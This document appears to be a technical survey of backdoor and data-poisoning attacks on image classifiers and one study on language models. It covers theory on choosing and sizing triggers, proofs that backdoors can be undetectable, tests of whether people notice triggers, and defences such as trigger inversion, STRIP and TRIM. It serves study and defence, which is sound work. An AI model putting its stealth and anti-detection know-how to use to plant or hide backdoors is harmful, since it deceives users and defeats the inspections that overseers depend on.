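The trigger and the distribution of clean images determine h, which measures how much triggered and clean images overlap. Where they overlap, the model receives conflicting labels for similar images and must get some wrong. More training data reduces R but not h. Wang and colleagues also prove lower limits on the errors, which show that overlap raises the errors themselves and not just the upper limits on them. Both results assume that clean images become rarer with distance from their class average in every direction, at least far from the average.

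If the images in each class follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s along the trigger's direction, h falls roughly as exp(−‖δ‖²/32s²), where ‖δ‖ is the trigger's L2 norm. A clean model's error typically falls as a power of the number of training images n, and h falls at least this fast only if ‖δ‖ is at least proportional to s·√(ln n). The best trigger direction is therefore the one in which clean images vary least. Wang and colleagues prove that an attack in that direction succeeds if ‖δ‖² exceeds one constant times ln n and fails if it is below a smaller constant times ln n.

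The trigger has to grow with the training set because the standard of success becomes stricter. Increasing the number of training images, n, from a thousand to a million doubles ln n and lengthens the trigger by only 41%.

If clean images do not vary in some direction, h is zero for any trigger in that direction, and even an arbitrarily small trigger succeeds. Wang and colleagues argue that image data often nearly meet this condition, because natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and that this explains why invisible triggers can work. The explanation also fits Liao and colleagues' result on handwritten digits, where the background hardly varies and brightening pixels by a single level was enough for the trigger to work.

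This result assumes that the victim's model learns the poisoned data about as quickly as clean data. With a tiny trigger, the model has to give different answers to two almost identical images, and ordinary training may be slow to learn such an abrupt change. The noise pattern with a blending ratio of 0.005 may have failed on CIFAR-10 for this reason. The theory also keeps ρ fixed as the training set grows. Wang and colleagues leave open whether an attack can succeed with a shrinking share of poisoned images, so their results do not explain attacks that need only a few dozen poisoned images.

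They tested the predictions on simulated points and on images. In the simulation, two clouds of points lay 6 units apart horizontally and varied less vertically than horizontally. With 100 training points and a poisoning rate of 20%, the error on triggered points was lowest for a vertical trigger. But the vertical direction was both the direction of least variation and perpendicular to the difference between the classes, so this test cannot show which property explains the result.

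One experiment on CIFAR-10 used a square patch in the corner of the image as the trigger. Raising the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30 out of 255 increased the attack's success rate from 87% to 99% and clean accuracy from 90% to 93%.

### Why a stronger training trigger can weaken the attack

Wang and colleagues use the same trigger in training and at test time, and in their theory a larger trigger is always better. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) lets the training and test triggers differ. The attacker can use a trigger of any strength in training, but the test trigger has a fixed size, like a sticker that must stay small on a road sign.

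The analysis covers linear classifiers, like the one in the earlier example, on two Gaussian classes. The attacker adds the trigger to images from one class and gives them the other class's label. Unlike theories that assume unlimited data, this analysis allows the number of pixel values in each image to be comparable to the number of training images.

They prove that the classifier's response to the trigger is strongest when the trigger used in training has some finite strength. If the training trigger is very weak, the correctly labelled majority outweighs the triggered images. If it is very strong, the classifier needs only a small weight on the trigger, as in the earlier linear example, so a test trigger of fixed strength has little effect.

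Flynn and colleagues also find that the response is greatest in the direction in which clean images vary least. A weight w on a direction with standard deviation s adds w²s² to the variance of the scores within each class, and the training loss penalises this variation. The classifier can therefore use a large weight where s is small. They prove this for the squared loss, and they prove the finite peak for a wider family of losses that includes the logistic loss, which is commonly used for classifiers.

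### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the classes are two equally large clouds of points centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), with a horizontal standard deviation of 1 and a vertical one of s. The attacker takes 10% of the training set, all from the left cloud, moves these points up by a and labels them as belonging to the right cloud. With unlimited data and no penalty on large weights, the formulas of Flynn and colleagues for the squared loss give the classifier the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with

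w₁ = (1.6s² + 0.18a²) / D

w₂ = 0.82a / D

D = 5s² + 0.46a²

A positive score means that the classifier assigns the point to the right-hand cloud. At test time, the trigger moves a point up by 2. Without poisoning, the classifier is 97.7% accurate and assigns 2.3% of triggered left-hand points to the right-hand cloud. The table shows the results with poisoning.

| Training shift a | Success, s = 0.5 | Clean accuracy, s = 0.5 | Success, s = 1 | Clean accuracy, s = 1 |
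|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44.3% | 96.5% | 7.3% | 97.4% |
| 1.5 | 79.9% | 94.4% | 25.5% | 95.6% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 95.6% | 35.4% | 94.4% |
| 8 | 19.3% | 97.3% | 18.6% | 96.3% |

The success rate peaks at a training shift of about 3 when the vertical variation s is 1, and at about 1.5 when s is 0.5. The peak rate is more than twice as high when s is 0.5.

The peak disappears if the test trigger is as strong as the training trigger. With s = 0.5, shifts of 1.5, 3 and 8 in both training and testing give success rates of 59.2%, 92.1% and 99.0%. The two theories agree when the same trigger is used in training and testing.

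Flynn and colleagues prove for the squared loss that the classifier's response to the real difference between the classes increases with training strength. In the example, w₁ rises from 0.32 with no shift towards 0.39 with a very large one. But with unlimited data, clean accuracy depends only on the ratio of w₂ to w₁, so it falls from 97.7% to 94.4% as the classifier learns the trigger, then recovers as w₂ shrinks.

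With limited data, random errors in the weights add noise to every score. A larger w₁ then helps because it increases the difference between the classes relative to the noise. Images with a weak trigger act as mislabelled examples and reduce w₁. A stronger trigger lets the classifier tell them apart from ordinary images, so they reduce w₁ less. Clean accuracy can therefore rise with trigger strength because the poisoning does less damage. For a very strong trigger, the classifier approaches the one it would have learned from the clean images alone.

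The balance between these effects depends on the data. Using averages and variances measured on CIFAR-10, Flynn and colleagues calculated that noise from limited data made up 19.7% of the variance in the classifier's scores, while the learned trigger contributed less than 0.5%. With a contribution that small, the initial dip seen in the two-dimensional example would be barely visible.

### Checks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18

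Flynn and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and automobiles, with about 9,600 training images and a poisoning rate of 5%. The trigger brightened a 2×2 patch in one corner. They tried 20 trigger strengths in training, with L2 norms from 0 to 1.5, and always tested with a norm of 0.5, which raises each of the patch's 12 colour values by about 37 levels out of 255.

With a linear classifier trained on the logistic loss, clean accuracy rose steadily with training strength, while the success rate rose and then fell. Artificial Gaussian data with the same means and variances gave closely matching curves, as did the theoretical predictions. Results from a ResNet-18, averaged over 25 runs, showed the same pattern. The theory does not cover deep networks, so the pattern may have a different cause there.

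To test the effect of direction, they replaced the patch with 20 patterns along which clean images vary by very different amounts. All had a norm of 0.5 in training and testing. Attacks on the ResNet-18 worked best in the directions in which clean images vary least. This is better evidence than Wang and colleagues have from real images. They compared four existing attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that WaNet and two others made larger changes, relative to the standard deviation, in pixel values that vary little. But dividing by a small standard deviation makes any change look large, and the four attacks differ in many other ways.

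### Unused directions and adversarial directions

Both theories favour directions in which clean images hardly vary. Triggers derived from adversarial examples seem to use the opposite kind of direction, since they exploit features the classifier already uses to recognise the target class. The theories and these attacks differ in three important assumptions.

Flynn and colleagues assume that the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes. They point out that two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and that nobody designs a patch to resemble a class. The assumption is reasonable for patches, but an adversarial pattern is optimised to imitate the target class. In the two-dimensional example, a horizontal trigger of length 2 carries half of the left-hand points across the boundary even without a backdoor, whereas a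 vertical trigger of the same length carries 2.3%.

Wang and colleagues do not make this assumption, but their upper limits leave out any benefit a trigger gains by moving images in among clean images of the target class, where the labels already agree with the attacker's. Their result about the best direction in effect concerns triggers long enough to separate triggered images from clean ones.

The poisoning rate also differs. At 10%, training can make the classifier respond to a direction it previously ignored. At 0.05%, the rate Narcissus used on CIFAR-10, the vertical trigger in the example with s = 0.5 succeeds at most 3.6% of the time, however strong it is in training, while the horizontal trigger still succeeds half the time. A linear model exaggerates this contrast, because a deep network can learn a new trigger from few images, as one did from falsely labelled patches in tests by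 Zeng and colleagues. But Narcissus keeps the labels correct, so the attacker depends more on what the classifier already recognises.

Finally, a classifier can depend on a direction in which images vary little. Suppose the right-hand cloud is now centred at a height of 0.1 and the left-hand cloud at −0.1, with a vertical standard deviation of 0.05. The best linear classifier weights each direction by the difference between the classes divided by the variance, which gives 4 horizontally and 80 vertically. A vertical trigger of length 0.2 now carries half of the left-hand points across the boundary even without a backdoor, while a horizontal one would need a length of 4. In this example, the direction of least variation is also the best adversarial direction. Flynn and colleagues' assumption excludes this case, because it requires the trigger to be unrelated to the class difference even after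 dividing by the variance.

The two theories therefore conflict mostly because they describe attackers in different circumstances. An attacker with many relabelled images can teach the classifier to use an empty direction, while one with few images, or with no falsely labelled images, gains more from features the classifier already has. A trigger optimised on a real network may combine the two methods, and neither theory covers that case.

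### Proofs that no efficient inspection can find a backdoor

The theory of detection comes from cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that backdoors can be undetectable in the strict sense defined earlier, but their results cover very different models depending on what the inspector can see.

| What the inspector has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for any chosen inputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
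| All weights and the training data | One hidden layer of random cosine units | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| All weights and the training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | The planted clique problem is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. If such functions exist, as much of cryptography assumes, an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that is undetectable to an inspector who sees only the classifier's answers. The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce, so seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone without the key to make new ones.

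This guarantee does not cover inspection of the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the mechanism from someone who examines the network, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that such a person could easily discover it.

The two results for inspectors who can read the weights are much stronger but apply to much simpler models. These networks have a single hidden layer with random incoming weights, and training changes only the part after that layer. One result covers networks with cosine units, and the other covers networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For the cosine networks, a reliable detector would also solve problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. For the ReLU networks, it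 would find a fully connected group of points hidden in a large random graph.

In both cases the attacker uses the unmodified training data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Proof that the provider ran the agreed training therefore does not protect the customer unless the customer also controls or verifies the randomness.

Undetectability in this sense implies that clean accuracy is essentially unchanged, since an inspector could otherwise test for the difference. If an honest training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, an undetectable backdoor for that method would give a classifier that looked just as robust, but anyone with the key could use a small perturbation to change its answer on any input. No efficient test of the finished model could therefore certify that it was safe.

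"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size. The theorems describe what happens as models grow, and do not prove that inspection would fail to find a backdoor in a particular network. For the ReLU networks, Eggen and colleagues note that an inspector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero, but more slowly than cryptographers usually require.

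The backdoors in the cosine networks can use very small triggers. For inputs with d values, the trigger changes about d^c of them and has an L2 norm of about d^c, where c can be any positive number. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this with a norm of about √d for naturally occurring adversarial examples. But these triggers are universal, so anyone who sees one image with and without the trigger can recover it by subtraction and reuse it. The signature-based backdoor prevents this reuse but is not hidden from someone who reads the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether one backdoor in a natural training procedure could both prevent reuse and stay hidden from someone who reads the weights.

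A user may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's outputs. If the noise is much larger than the trigger, adding the trigger hardly changes the averaged output. This holds for any model, even a maliciously built one, but the averaged model stays accurate only if the correct answer varies smoothly between nearby inputs. The user must also know roughly how large the trigger might be. Neutralising a smaller trigger takes less noise, which does less harm to clean accuracy.

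### From random networks to trained ones

Practical image classifiers have many layers and learn most of their weights from data. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters for proving that a backdoor is undetectable. If the weights of a network without a backdoor come from a known random distribution, detecting a backdoor becomes a precise question of whether the network's weights came from that distribution or a slightly different one. But nobody has a formula for the distribution of trained weights, and in a deep network any change also passes through several further layers.

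Kalavasis and colleagues extended undetectability to arbitrary networks using a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs, but Choudhary and colleagues note that the technique is still impractical. Their own result covers pre-trained image classifiers, but Eggen and colleagues point out that it compares the backdoored model with a version of the pre-trained model that has random noise added to its weights, not with the original. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger property, under which an inspector who has the weights could not detect the backdoor even with unlimited computing power.

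Eggen and colleagues conjecture that a backdoor in two modern types of image classifier, ResNet and the Vision Transformer, can be undetectable to an inspector who has the weights. They describe detection as a statistical test between two unknown distributions of weights and argue that no practical test can distinguish them. In their experiments, the backdoors remained effective against the detection and repair methods they tried.

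This conjecture is still several steps from a proof. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a detector would solve a problem widely believed to be hard, but Eggen and colleagues have no such link. In Goldwasser and colleagues' proof, both the weights and the attacker's secret are random. In Eggen and colleagues' attack, training has shaped the weights in unknown ways, and the secret depends on how the network separates its classes, so an inspector might be able to estimate it. The conjecture also assumes that the inspector cannot train a clean model for comparison. It applies only to suitable settings of the attack, and Eggen and colleagues do not know exactly which ones are suitable. Resistance to existing detectors is also weaker evidence than Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem, which covers every efficient detector.

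On clean CIFAR-10 images, one backdoored ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 89%, against 94% for the clean model. On clean tissue images, the accuracy of one fell from 93% to 84%. The Vision Transformers lost at most three percentage points. An inspector who knew what accuracy to expect from honest training could treat the larger gaps as a warning, so the models with those gaps would probably not meet the formal definition.

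The same experiments also tested each trigger on a clean model, a comparison missing from many of the attacks described earlier. The ResNet-18 trigger for turning ships into trucks worked 93% of the time with the backdoor and 33% without it. On the Vision Transformer, a trigger for turning automobiles into trucks worked 95% of the time with the backdoor and 91% without it, a difference within the margins of error. The backdoor contributed a great deal to the first trigger's success and perhaps nothing to the second's, since the second trigger was already an effective adversarial example. This is expected when an attack exploits class differences that the network has already learned.

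### Backdoors planted only through labels

The undetectability proofs require an attacker who can interfere with training or the finished model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on attackers who can do neither. The result is about the rule for whether an input counts as triggered, and it applies when that rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

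If ordinary training on a certain number of labelled examples installs the backdoor, the training procedure has learned the attacker's rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of similar examples, labelled as triggered or not, can run the same procedure and obtain a model that follows the rule about equally well. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker's training cannot install it. A secret key does not help the attacker, because it can affect the model only through the labels.

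Kaneko's experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this argument. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the rule was a problem that cryptographers believe is hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

The proof does not depend on the type of network, so it covers image classifiers. However, it requires training and test inputs to come from the same distribution, which excludes attacks such as Narcissus that strengthen the trigger at test time. It also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs. Someone who has just downloaded a classifier usually has none, and the theorem does not provide a way to find them or to tell whether the classifier has a backdoor.

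## Tests with human viewers and image-similarity scores

Nguyen and Tran designed a test of how easily people notice WaNet's warp, and Doan and colleagues repeated it for LIRA's learned noise. This test provides the most informative comparison of how noticeable different triggers are to people.

### The traffic-sign test

In both cases, the researchers picked 25 images at random from GTSRB, made an altered copy of each and mixed the copies with the originals. They explained to 40 people how the attack works, then asked them whether each of the 50 images was genuine. This gave 2,000 answers per attack.

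Both papers report the share of wrong answers. For LIRA, viewers misjudged 60.8% of the altered images and 40.0% of the clean ones. The figures were 38.6% and 17.4% for WaNet, and 8.7% and 6.1% for visible patches.

LIRA's viewers were about as accurate as guessing. They called 60.8% of the altered images genuine and the other 39.2% altered, but they also called 40.0% of the clean images altered. Answering "altered" at random four times in ten, without looking at the images, would give almost the same result. Over all 50 images, the viewers were wrong 50.4% of the time.

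The results are easier to interpret when split into a hit rate, the share of altered images that viewers call altered, and a false-alarm rate, the share of clean images that they call altered. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in perception research, combines the two rates into d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well viewers can tell the images apart, separately from how readily they answer "altered".

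The theory assumes that every image gives the viewer some impression of oddness. These impressions follow a bell curve for clean images and another of the same width for altered images. The viewer answers "altered" whenever the impression exceeds a personal threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

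With WaNet, 17.4% of the clean images and 61.4% of the altered images exceeded the threshold. The threshold therefore lies 0.94 standard deviations above the centre of the clean curve and 0.29 below the centre of the altered curve, so the distance between the centres, d′, is 1.23. With LIRA, the threshold lies 0.25 above the centre of the clean curve and 0.27 above the centre of the altered one, so d′ is −0.02, or practically zero. Neither paper calculates d′, but it follows from their error rates.

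| Trigger | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine-wave stripes | 97.3% | 2.6% | 3.9 |
| Blended pattern | 98.6% | 10.1% | 3.5 |
| Reflection | 97.7% | 13.1% | 3.1 |
| Patch | 91.3% | 6.1% | 2.9 |
| WaNet's warp | 61.4% | 17.4% | 1.2 |
| LIRA's noise | 39.2% | 40.0% | 0.0 |

Viewers in WaNet's test mistook 38.6% of the altered images for unaltered ones. They called 39.4% of all images altered, and guessing at that rate would have produced errors on 60.6% of the altered images, so they did much better than chance. Nguyen and Tran describe the 38.6% error rate as not far from the 50% expected from random choice, but 50% is the right comparison only if viewers call half of all images altered. Nguyen and Tran also explain that in the images viewers spotted most often, a round sign was not quite round or a sign's edge was slightly curved.

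The changes that LIRA's viewers had to detect were much smaller. LIRA limited each change to about 1.3 colour levels, and an ordinary screen shows only whole levels, so no displayed value would have differed from the original by more than one or two levels.

The result is also fairly precise. LIRA's hit rate was 0.8 percentage points below its false-alarm rate, and the margin of error on that difference would be about 4 points if all the answers were independent. The true margin is wider, because the answers come from only 40 people and 25 traffic signs. Still, if four of the 40 viewers had spotted every altered image without a false alarm while the rest guessed, the hit rate would have been ten points above the false-alarm rate.

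### Limits of the test

In both papers, the researchers tested their own attack. LIRA's comparison figures for patches, blending, reflections and WaNet are identical to those in the WaNet paper, so Doan and colleagues appear to have reused them without saying so. If they did, the same viewers probably never judged LIRA and WaNet under the same conditions. The gap is unlikely to come from one group being more willing to call images altered, since LIRA's viewers did so for 39.6% of images and WaNet's for 39.4%. Differences in the viewers' training or in how the images were displayed might explain some of the gap, but probably not a fall in d′ from 1.2 to zero.

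Both tests used images of traffic signs, which the classifiers received at 32 by 32 pixels. The descriptions of the tests omit how large the images appeared on screen and how long people could look at them. Lin, Chen and colleagues warn that their ImageNet triggers may seem invisible in small reproductions only because of the size, so they print enlarged versions.

The subject of the picture probably affects how visible a trigger is, too. Signs have regular outlines that make a warp easy to spot, whereas the same warp might pass unnoticed on an animal's fur. Faint noise could be easier to see in a large photograph with a clear sky than on a small, blurry sign. The traffic-sign test is therefore good evidence that people cannot see LIRA's trigger on small images, but it did not include large photographs.

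A trigger that people can see in a test may still be hard to catch by looking through images, because half of the test images were altered, far more than an inspector would normally encounter. If one image in a thousand carried a trigger and viewers kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, only about one in 280 of the images they flagged for WaNet would be altered, and only one in 68 for the visible patch. Real inspectors might become more cautious about flagging images when triggers are rare, but they would then miss more of the triggers.

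### Tests that ask viewers to choose

In *Sneaky Spikes*, Abad, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) asked 25 people to pick out the one image containing a trigger from sets of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The images came from event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking ordinary photographs.

On average, 50.6% of the participants found a fixed patch, 73.3% found one that moved between frames, and 84% found one whose position and colour the attack chose according to activity in the recording. Visibility depended heavily on location, and participants failed to find triggers in the busiest part of the image.

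The same researchers also tested a generated trigger that varied from image to image. At one strength, 96% of the participants found it, but at a tenth of that strength, only 4% (one person out of 25) did. Unlike LIRA's result, this is below chance. Guessing would produce about six correct answers, and one or none would occur less than 1% of the time. One possible explanation is that everyone saw the same four images and a clean one happened to look odd. The test suggests that the fainter trigger was hard to see, but measuring how hard would require more image sets.

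*Megatron* (2024), which describes an attack on Vision Transformers, reports two tests in which volunteers saw an original and its altered version side by side. In the first, they rated each pair's similarity from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the images looked exactly the same. More than half of the altered images scored above 4.9. The description mentions no pairs of identical images, so there is no baseline for that score.

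In the second test, the volunteers had to pick the malicious image from each pair. For about half of the images, fewer than 48% of the choices were correct, which the paper compares to random guessing. This figure covers only the half on which the trigger was harder to spot. If the volunteers had always been right about the other half, the average could have been as high as 74%. The result for the median image can therefore be close to chance even when the trigger is obvious on many images.

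Triggers can also be harder to find when clean images look odd. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add the trigger while an image generator is producing a picture for the training set. They argue that the generator's usual flaws help to hide the trigger. In signal detection terms, such flaws would move the clean curve towards the altered one and reduce d′, even if the trigger were no fainter. A person inspecting such a picture would also have no original photograph to compare it with.

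### Noticing a change without suspecting an attack

In the tests described so far, people were told to look for altered images or to compare an image with its original. Someone who comes across a triggered image in ordinary work may notice a mark on it without finding it suspicious.

*Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that adds a universal trigger to test images. It leaves the training alone, so it does not plant a backdoor. The trigger consists of patterns typical of the target class and is often visible. The researchers showed 20 volunteers 50 images with the trigger at 60% to 100% of its original strength. The volunteers named the object in each image and marked the image as normal, abnormal or free of visible triggers.

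More than 95% of the volunteers could still name the object correctly. Even when about 86% of them noticed the trigger, around 60% considered the image normal, so at least 46% must have noticed the trigger and still accepted the image. They took the pattern for a watermark or a sign of poor image quality, such as a reflection.

Most of the volunteers noticed the triggers, which contradicts Ge and colleagues' conclusion that people do not easily notice their triggered images. The survey supports a narrower claim, that many people who see a trigger will find an innocent explanation for it. Even that claim needs a comparison with clean images, which the description of the survey does not mention. The trigger would have aroused no extra suspicion if volunteers also marked 40% of clean images as abnormal, but a good deal if they marked none.

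A paper that claims people cannot see a trigger needs a test like the traffic-sign one, in which viewers know what to look for. If it claims only that people will not act on the trigger, it should use viewers who have had no warning and include clean images for comparison. A trigger that passes the first kind of test will also pass the second, since people cannot become suspicious of a change they cannot see, but a trigger that passes the second may still be visible.

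When Ge and colleagues faded the trigger, volunteers were more likely to consider the images normal, but the attack succeeded less often. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 98.7% with the trigger at full strength to 74.8% at 60% strength.

### Disagreements between similarity scores

Viewer tests are slow and expensive, so many papers use PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS instead. A score is a good substitute if it ranks triggers in the same order as people do, but these three sometimes give different rankings.

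Lin, Chen and colleagues compared their ImageNet triggers with those of Univ, an older attack that also covers every class. Of the three scores, only LPIPS is lower for more similar images.

| Trigger | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univ | 19.3 dB | 0.824 | 0.297 |
| IU, threshold 26 dB | 26.4 dB | 0.694 | 0.414 |
| IU, threshold 28 dB | 28.7 dB | 0.785 | 0.319 |
| IU, threshold 30 dB | 30.0 dB | 0.895 | 0.280 |
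| IU, threshold 34 dB | 34.1 dB | 0.906 | 0.191 |

At the 28-decibel threshold, IU's trigger has about a third of the overall magnitude of Univ's, yet it scores worse on both SSIM and LPIPS. IU's trigger is better on all three scores only from 30 decibels upwards. All three scores improve together as IU's trigger gets fainter, but they conflict when used to compare different kinds of pattern.

Two changes to an image can have the same PSNR but very different SSIM scores. On a flat grey area with a value of 0.5, brightening every pixel by 8/255 and adding a checkerboard of the same strength both give a PSNR of 30.1 decibels. With the usual SSIM constants, the brightening scores 0.998 and the checkerboard about 0.48, because the checkerboard adds texture where there was none. If the area already has strong texture, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the checkerboard scores 0.99.

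This may be what happened with IU and Univ. If Univ's pattern mostly changes the colour of broad areas while IU's adds fine noise, SSIM will penalise IU more for a change of the same size. LPIPS may also penalise IU, because IU's triggers are optimised to change the kind of network features that LPIPS compares. The LPIPS score could therefore rise without the trigger becoming easier for people to see.

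It is not obvious which score is right. Lin, Chen and colleagues describe Univ's triggers as visibly intrusive and IU's at 28 decibels as minimally visible, which agrees with PSNR. They chose the range from 26 to 34 decibels because most other attacks described as invisible fall within it, so the range is a convention of the field and was not derived from tests with viewers. Viewers could not detect LIRA's trigger, but its PSNR is at least 46 decibels, so that result is not evidence that people would miss a trigger at 30 decibels.

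### Disagreements between scores and people

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) measured SSIM and LPIPS for four well-known triggers. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 SSIM | CIFAR-10 LPIPS | Tiny ImageNet SSIM | Tiny ImageNet LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White 3×3 patch | 0.942 | 0.018 | 0.937 | 0.107 |
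| WaNet's warp | 0.943 | 0.007 | 0.935 | 0.026 |
| Blended cartoon | 0.495 | 0.019 | 0.751 | 0.015 |
| Input-aware pattern | 0.014 | 0.236 | 0.029 | 0.591 |

The white patch and the warp are almost equally close to the original by SSIM, but viewers in the traffic-sign test detected patches far more easily than warps, with a d′ of 2.9 against 1.2. SSIM averages over the whole picture, most of which a small patch leaves untouched, whereas a person needs to find only one odd spot. *Sneaky Spikes* describes the same problem with event-camera images, where a fixed patch and a generated trigger had similar SSIM although only the patch was obvious.

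LPIPS separates the patch from the warp, but it may understate how noticeable the blended cartoon is. On Tiny ImageNet, it rates the cartoon as the least noticeable of the four triggers, whereas viewers of traffic signs caught 98.6% of the images with a blended pattern. The images and possibly the blending strength differed between the two experiments, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason to doubt that a low LPIPS means people will miss a trigger. SSIM, by contrast, rates the cartoon as much more noticeable than the patch on both datasets.

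The input-aware pattern is the most noticeable by both scores. Its SSIM is close to zero, so the altered image shares almost no local structure with the original. These figures come from Abad, Franch and colleagues' own version of the attack, so they may not apply to others.

The researchers treat an LPIPS above 0.5 as perceptible to people. By that rule, the input-aware pattern is visible on Tiny ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, although its SSIM is even lower on CIFAR-10. A white square in the corner of a picture also scores well below 0.5, so a score under the threshold cannot establish that a trigger is invisible.

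Abad, Franch and colleagues nevertheless use this threshold to describe new triggers as stealthy. These triggers activate an existing backdoor without resembling its original trigger. On CIFAR-10 models with a patch backdoor, they had an LPIPS of 0.127, well below 0.5, but an SSIM of only 0.25, far worse than the white patch's.

The SSIM figure is puzzling because the new triggers changed no colour value by more than 8/255. They still scored lower than the checkerboard with changes of that size does on plain grey, where added texture lowers SSIM most. Allowing changes four times as large hardly affected either score, with LPIPS still at 0.127 and SSIM at 0.22. The measurements may therefore include some difference between the images other than the trigger. If so, neither score measures how visible these triggers are.

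## Comparative tests of detection and repair

A program may still find traces of a trigger that people cannot see. A defender who has the classifier can search it for a trigger, test each incoming image, or repair the network without first confirming that it has a backdoor. These methods rely on different assumptions about how a trigger works, and faint, spread-out or image-specific triggers violate only some of these assumptions.

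### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion turns the attacker's main tool, gradient descent on the pixels, against the backdoor. In Neural Cleanse, the best-known version, the defender picks a class t and looks for a mask M and a pattern Δ that together send clean images to that class. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Shaping*, write the quantity to minimise as

Σ ℓ(f((1 − M)·x + M·Δ), t) + λ·‖M‖₁

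The sum runs over a small set of clean images x. The mask M holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the pattern's pixel. ‖M‖₁ is the total of these numbers, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. The defender repeats the search for every class. Making the model assign all images to one class normally takes a large mask, so if one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, the defender flags the model and takes that class to be the target.

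Zhu and colleagues observe that backdoors usually respond to many variations of their trigger, so an inversion search only has to come close to the original. This may explain why inversion has done well in competitions. In TrojAI, a US government research programme, teams built detectors to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Zhu and colleagues count nine of 11 rounds won by inversion methods and two by methods that analyse the weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) devotes a chapter to each approach. The count doesn't separate visible from invisible triggers, and the programme also covered language models, so the count is weak evidence of how well inversion works on faint patterns in images.

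The mask term favours compact triggers. A 3×3 patch on a 32×32 image needs a mask that adds up to 9. Changing every colour value of a plain mid-grey image by 8/255 needs a mask value of about 0.063 at each of the 1,024 pixels, which adds up to 64. With a mask this large, the true target class may no longer stand out from the others. A warp like WaNet's cannot be written as a mask and a fixed pattern, and with image-specific triggers no single pattern has to work on every image. However, faintness alone is not enough to defeat the search, since an inversion defence flagged the true target class each time Li and colleagues ran it on their universal noise triggers.

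Later methods try not to assume that the trigger is a compact patch. FeatureRE searches the network's features and relies on triggered images lying apart from clean ones there. BTI-DBF trains a generator that changes the features linked to the backdoor while preserving the ones the network uses for clean images. Unicorn's search can also transform the image before adding a pattern. This flexibility can cause false alarms. Xu and colleagues report that Unicorn tended to flag every class as a backdoor target, even in models trained only on clean data.

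### Testing incoming images

STRIP is a test for images that arrive while the classifier is in use. The defender superimposes several clean pictures on the suspicious image, one at a time, and looks at the classifier's answers. For an ordinary image, the answers vary with the added picture. If the image contains a strong trigger, they stay on the target class. STRIP measures this with entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

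where pₖ is the probability the classifier gives to class k. With ten classes, H is 3.3 if all are equally likely and about 0.1 if one class has 99% and the rest share the remainder. Consistently low entropy across the blends therefore points to a trigger. The defender needs some clean pictures but no access to the weights.

The test depends on the trigger still working after blending. Averaging two pictures halves the strength of a faint added pattern. In tests by Lin, Zhao and colleagues, that was enough to make the blended cartoon trigger almost useless. A trigger computed for one image may also stop working when that image is mixed with another. In both cases the classifier's predictions vary, as they would for a clean image.

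*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) proposes a defence called TRIM that needs neither clean images nor the classifier's weights. TRIM divides the image into regions, fills in one region at a time with plausible content and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. It then fills in every region whose replacement changed the answer and classifies the result. It skips regions larger than a quarter of the image, since removing the main object would change the answer too.

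Over five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average success rate from 97.9% to 3.8%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 91.9% to 85.8%. On ten classes of ImageNet, success fell from 78.5% to 5.1% and clean accuracy from 81.6% to 76.8%. (One of those ImageNet attacks had a success rate of only 10.5% before any defence. Without it, success fell from 95.5% to 4.8%.)

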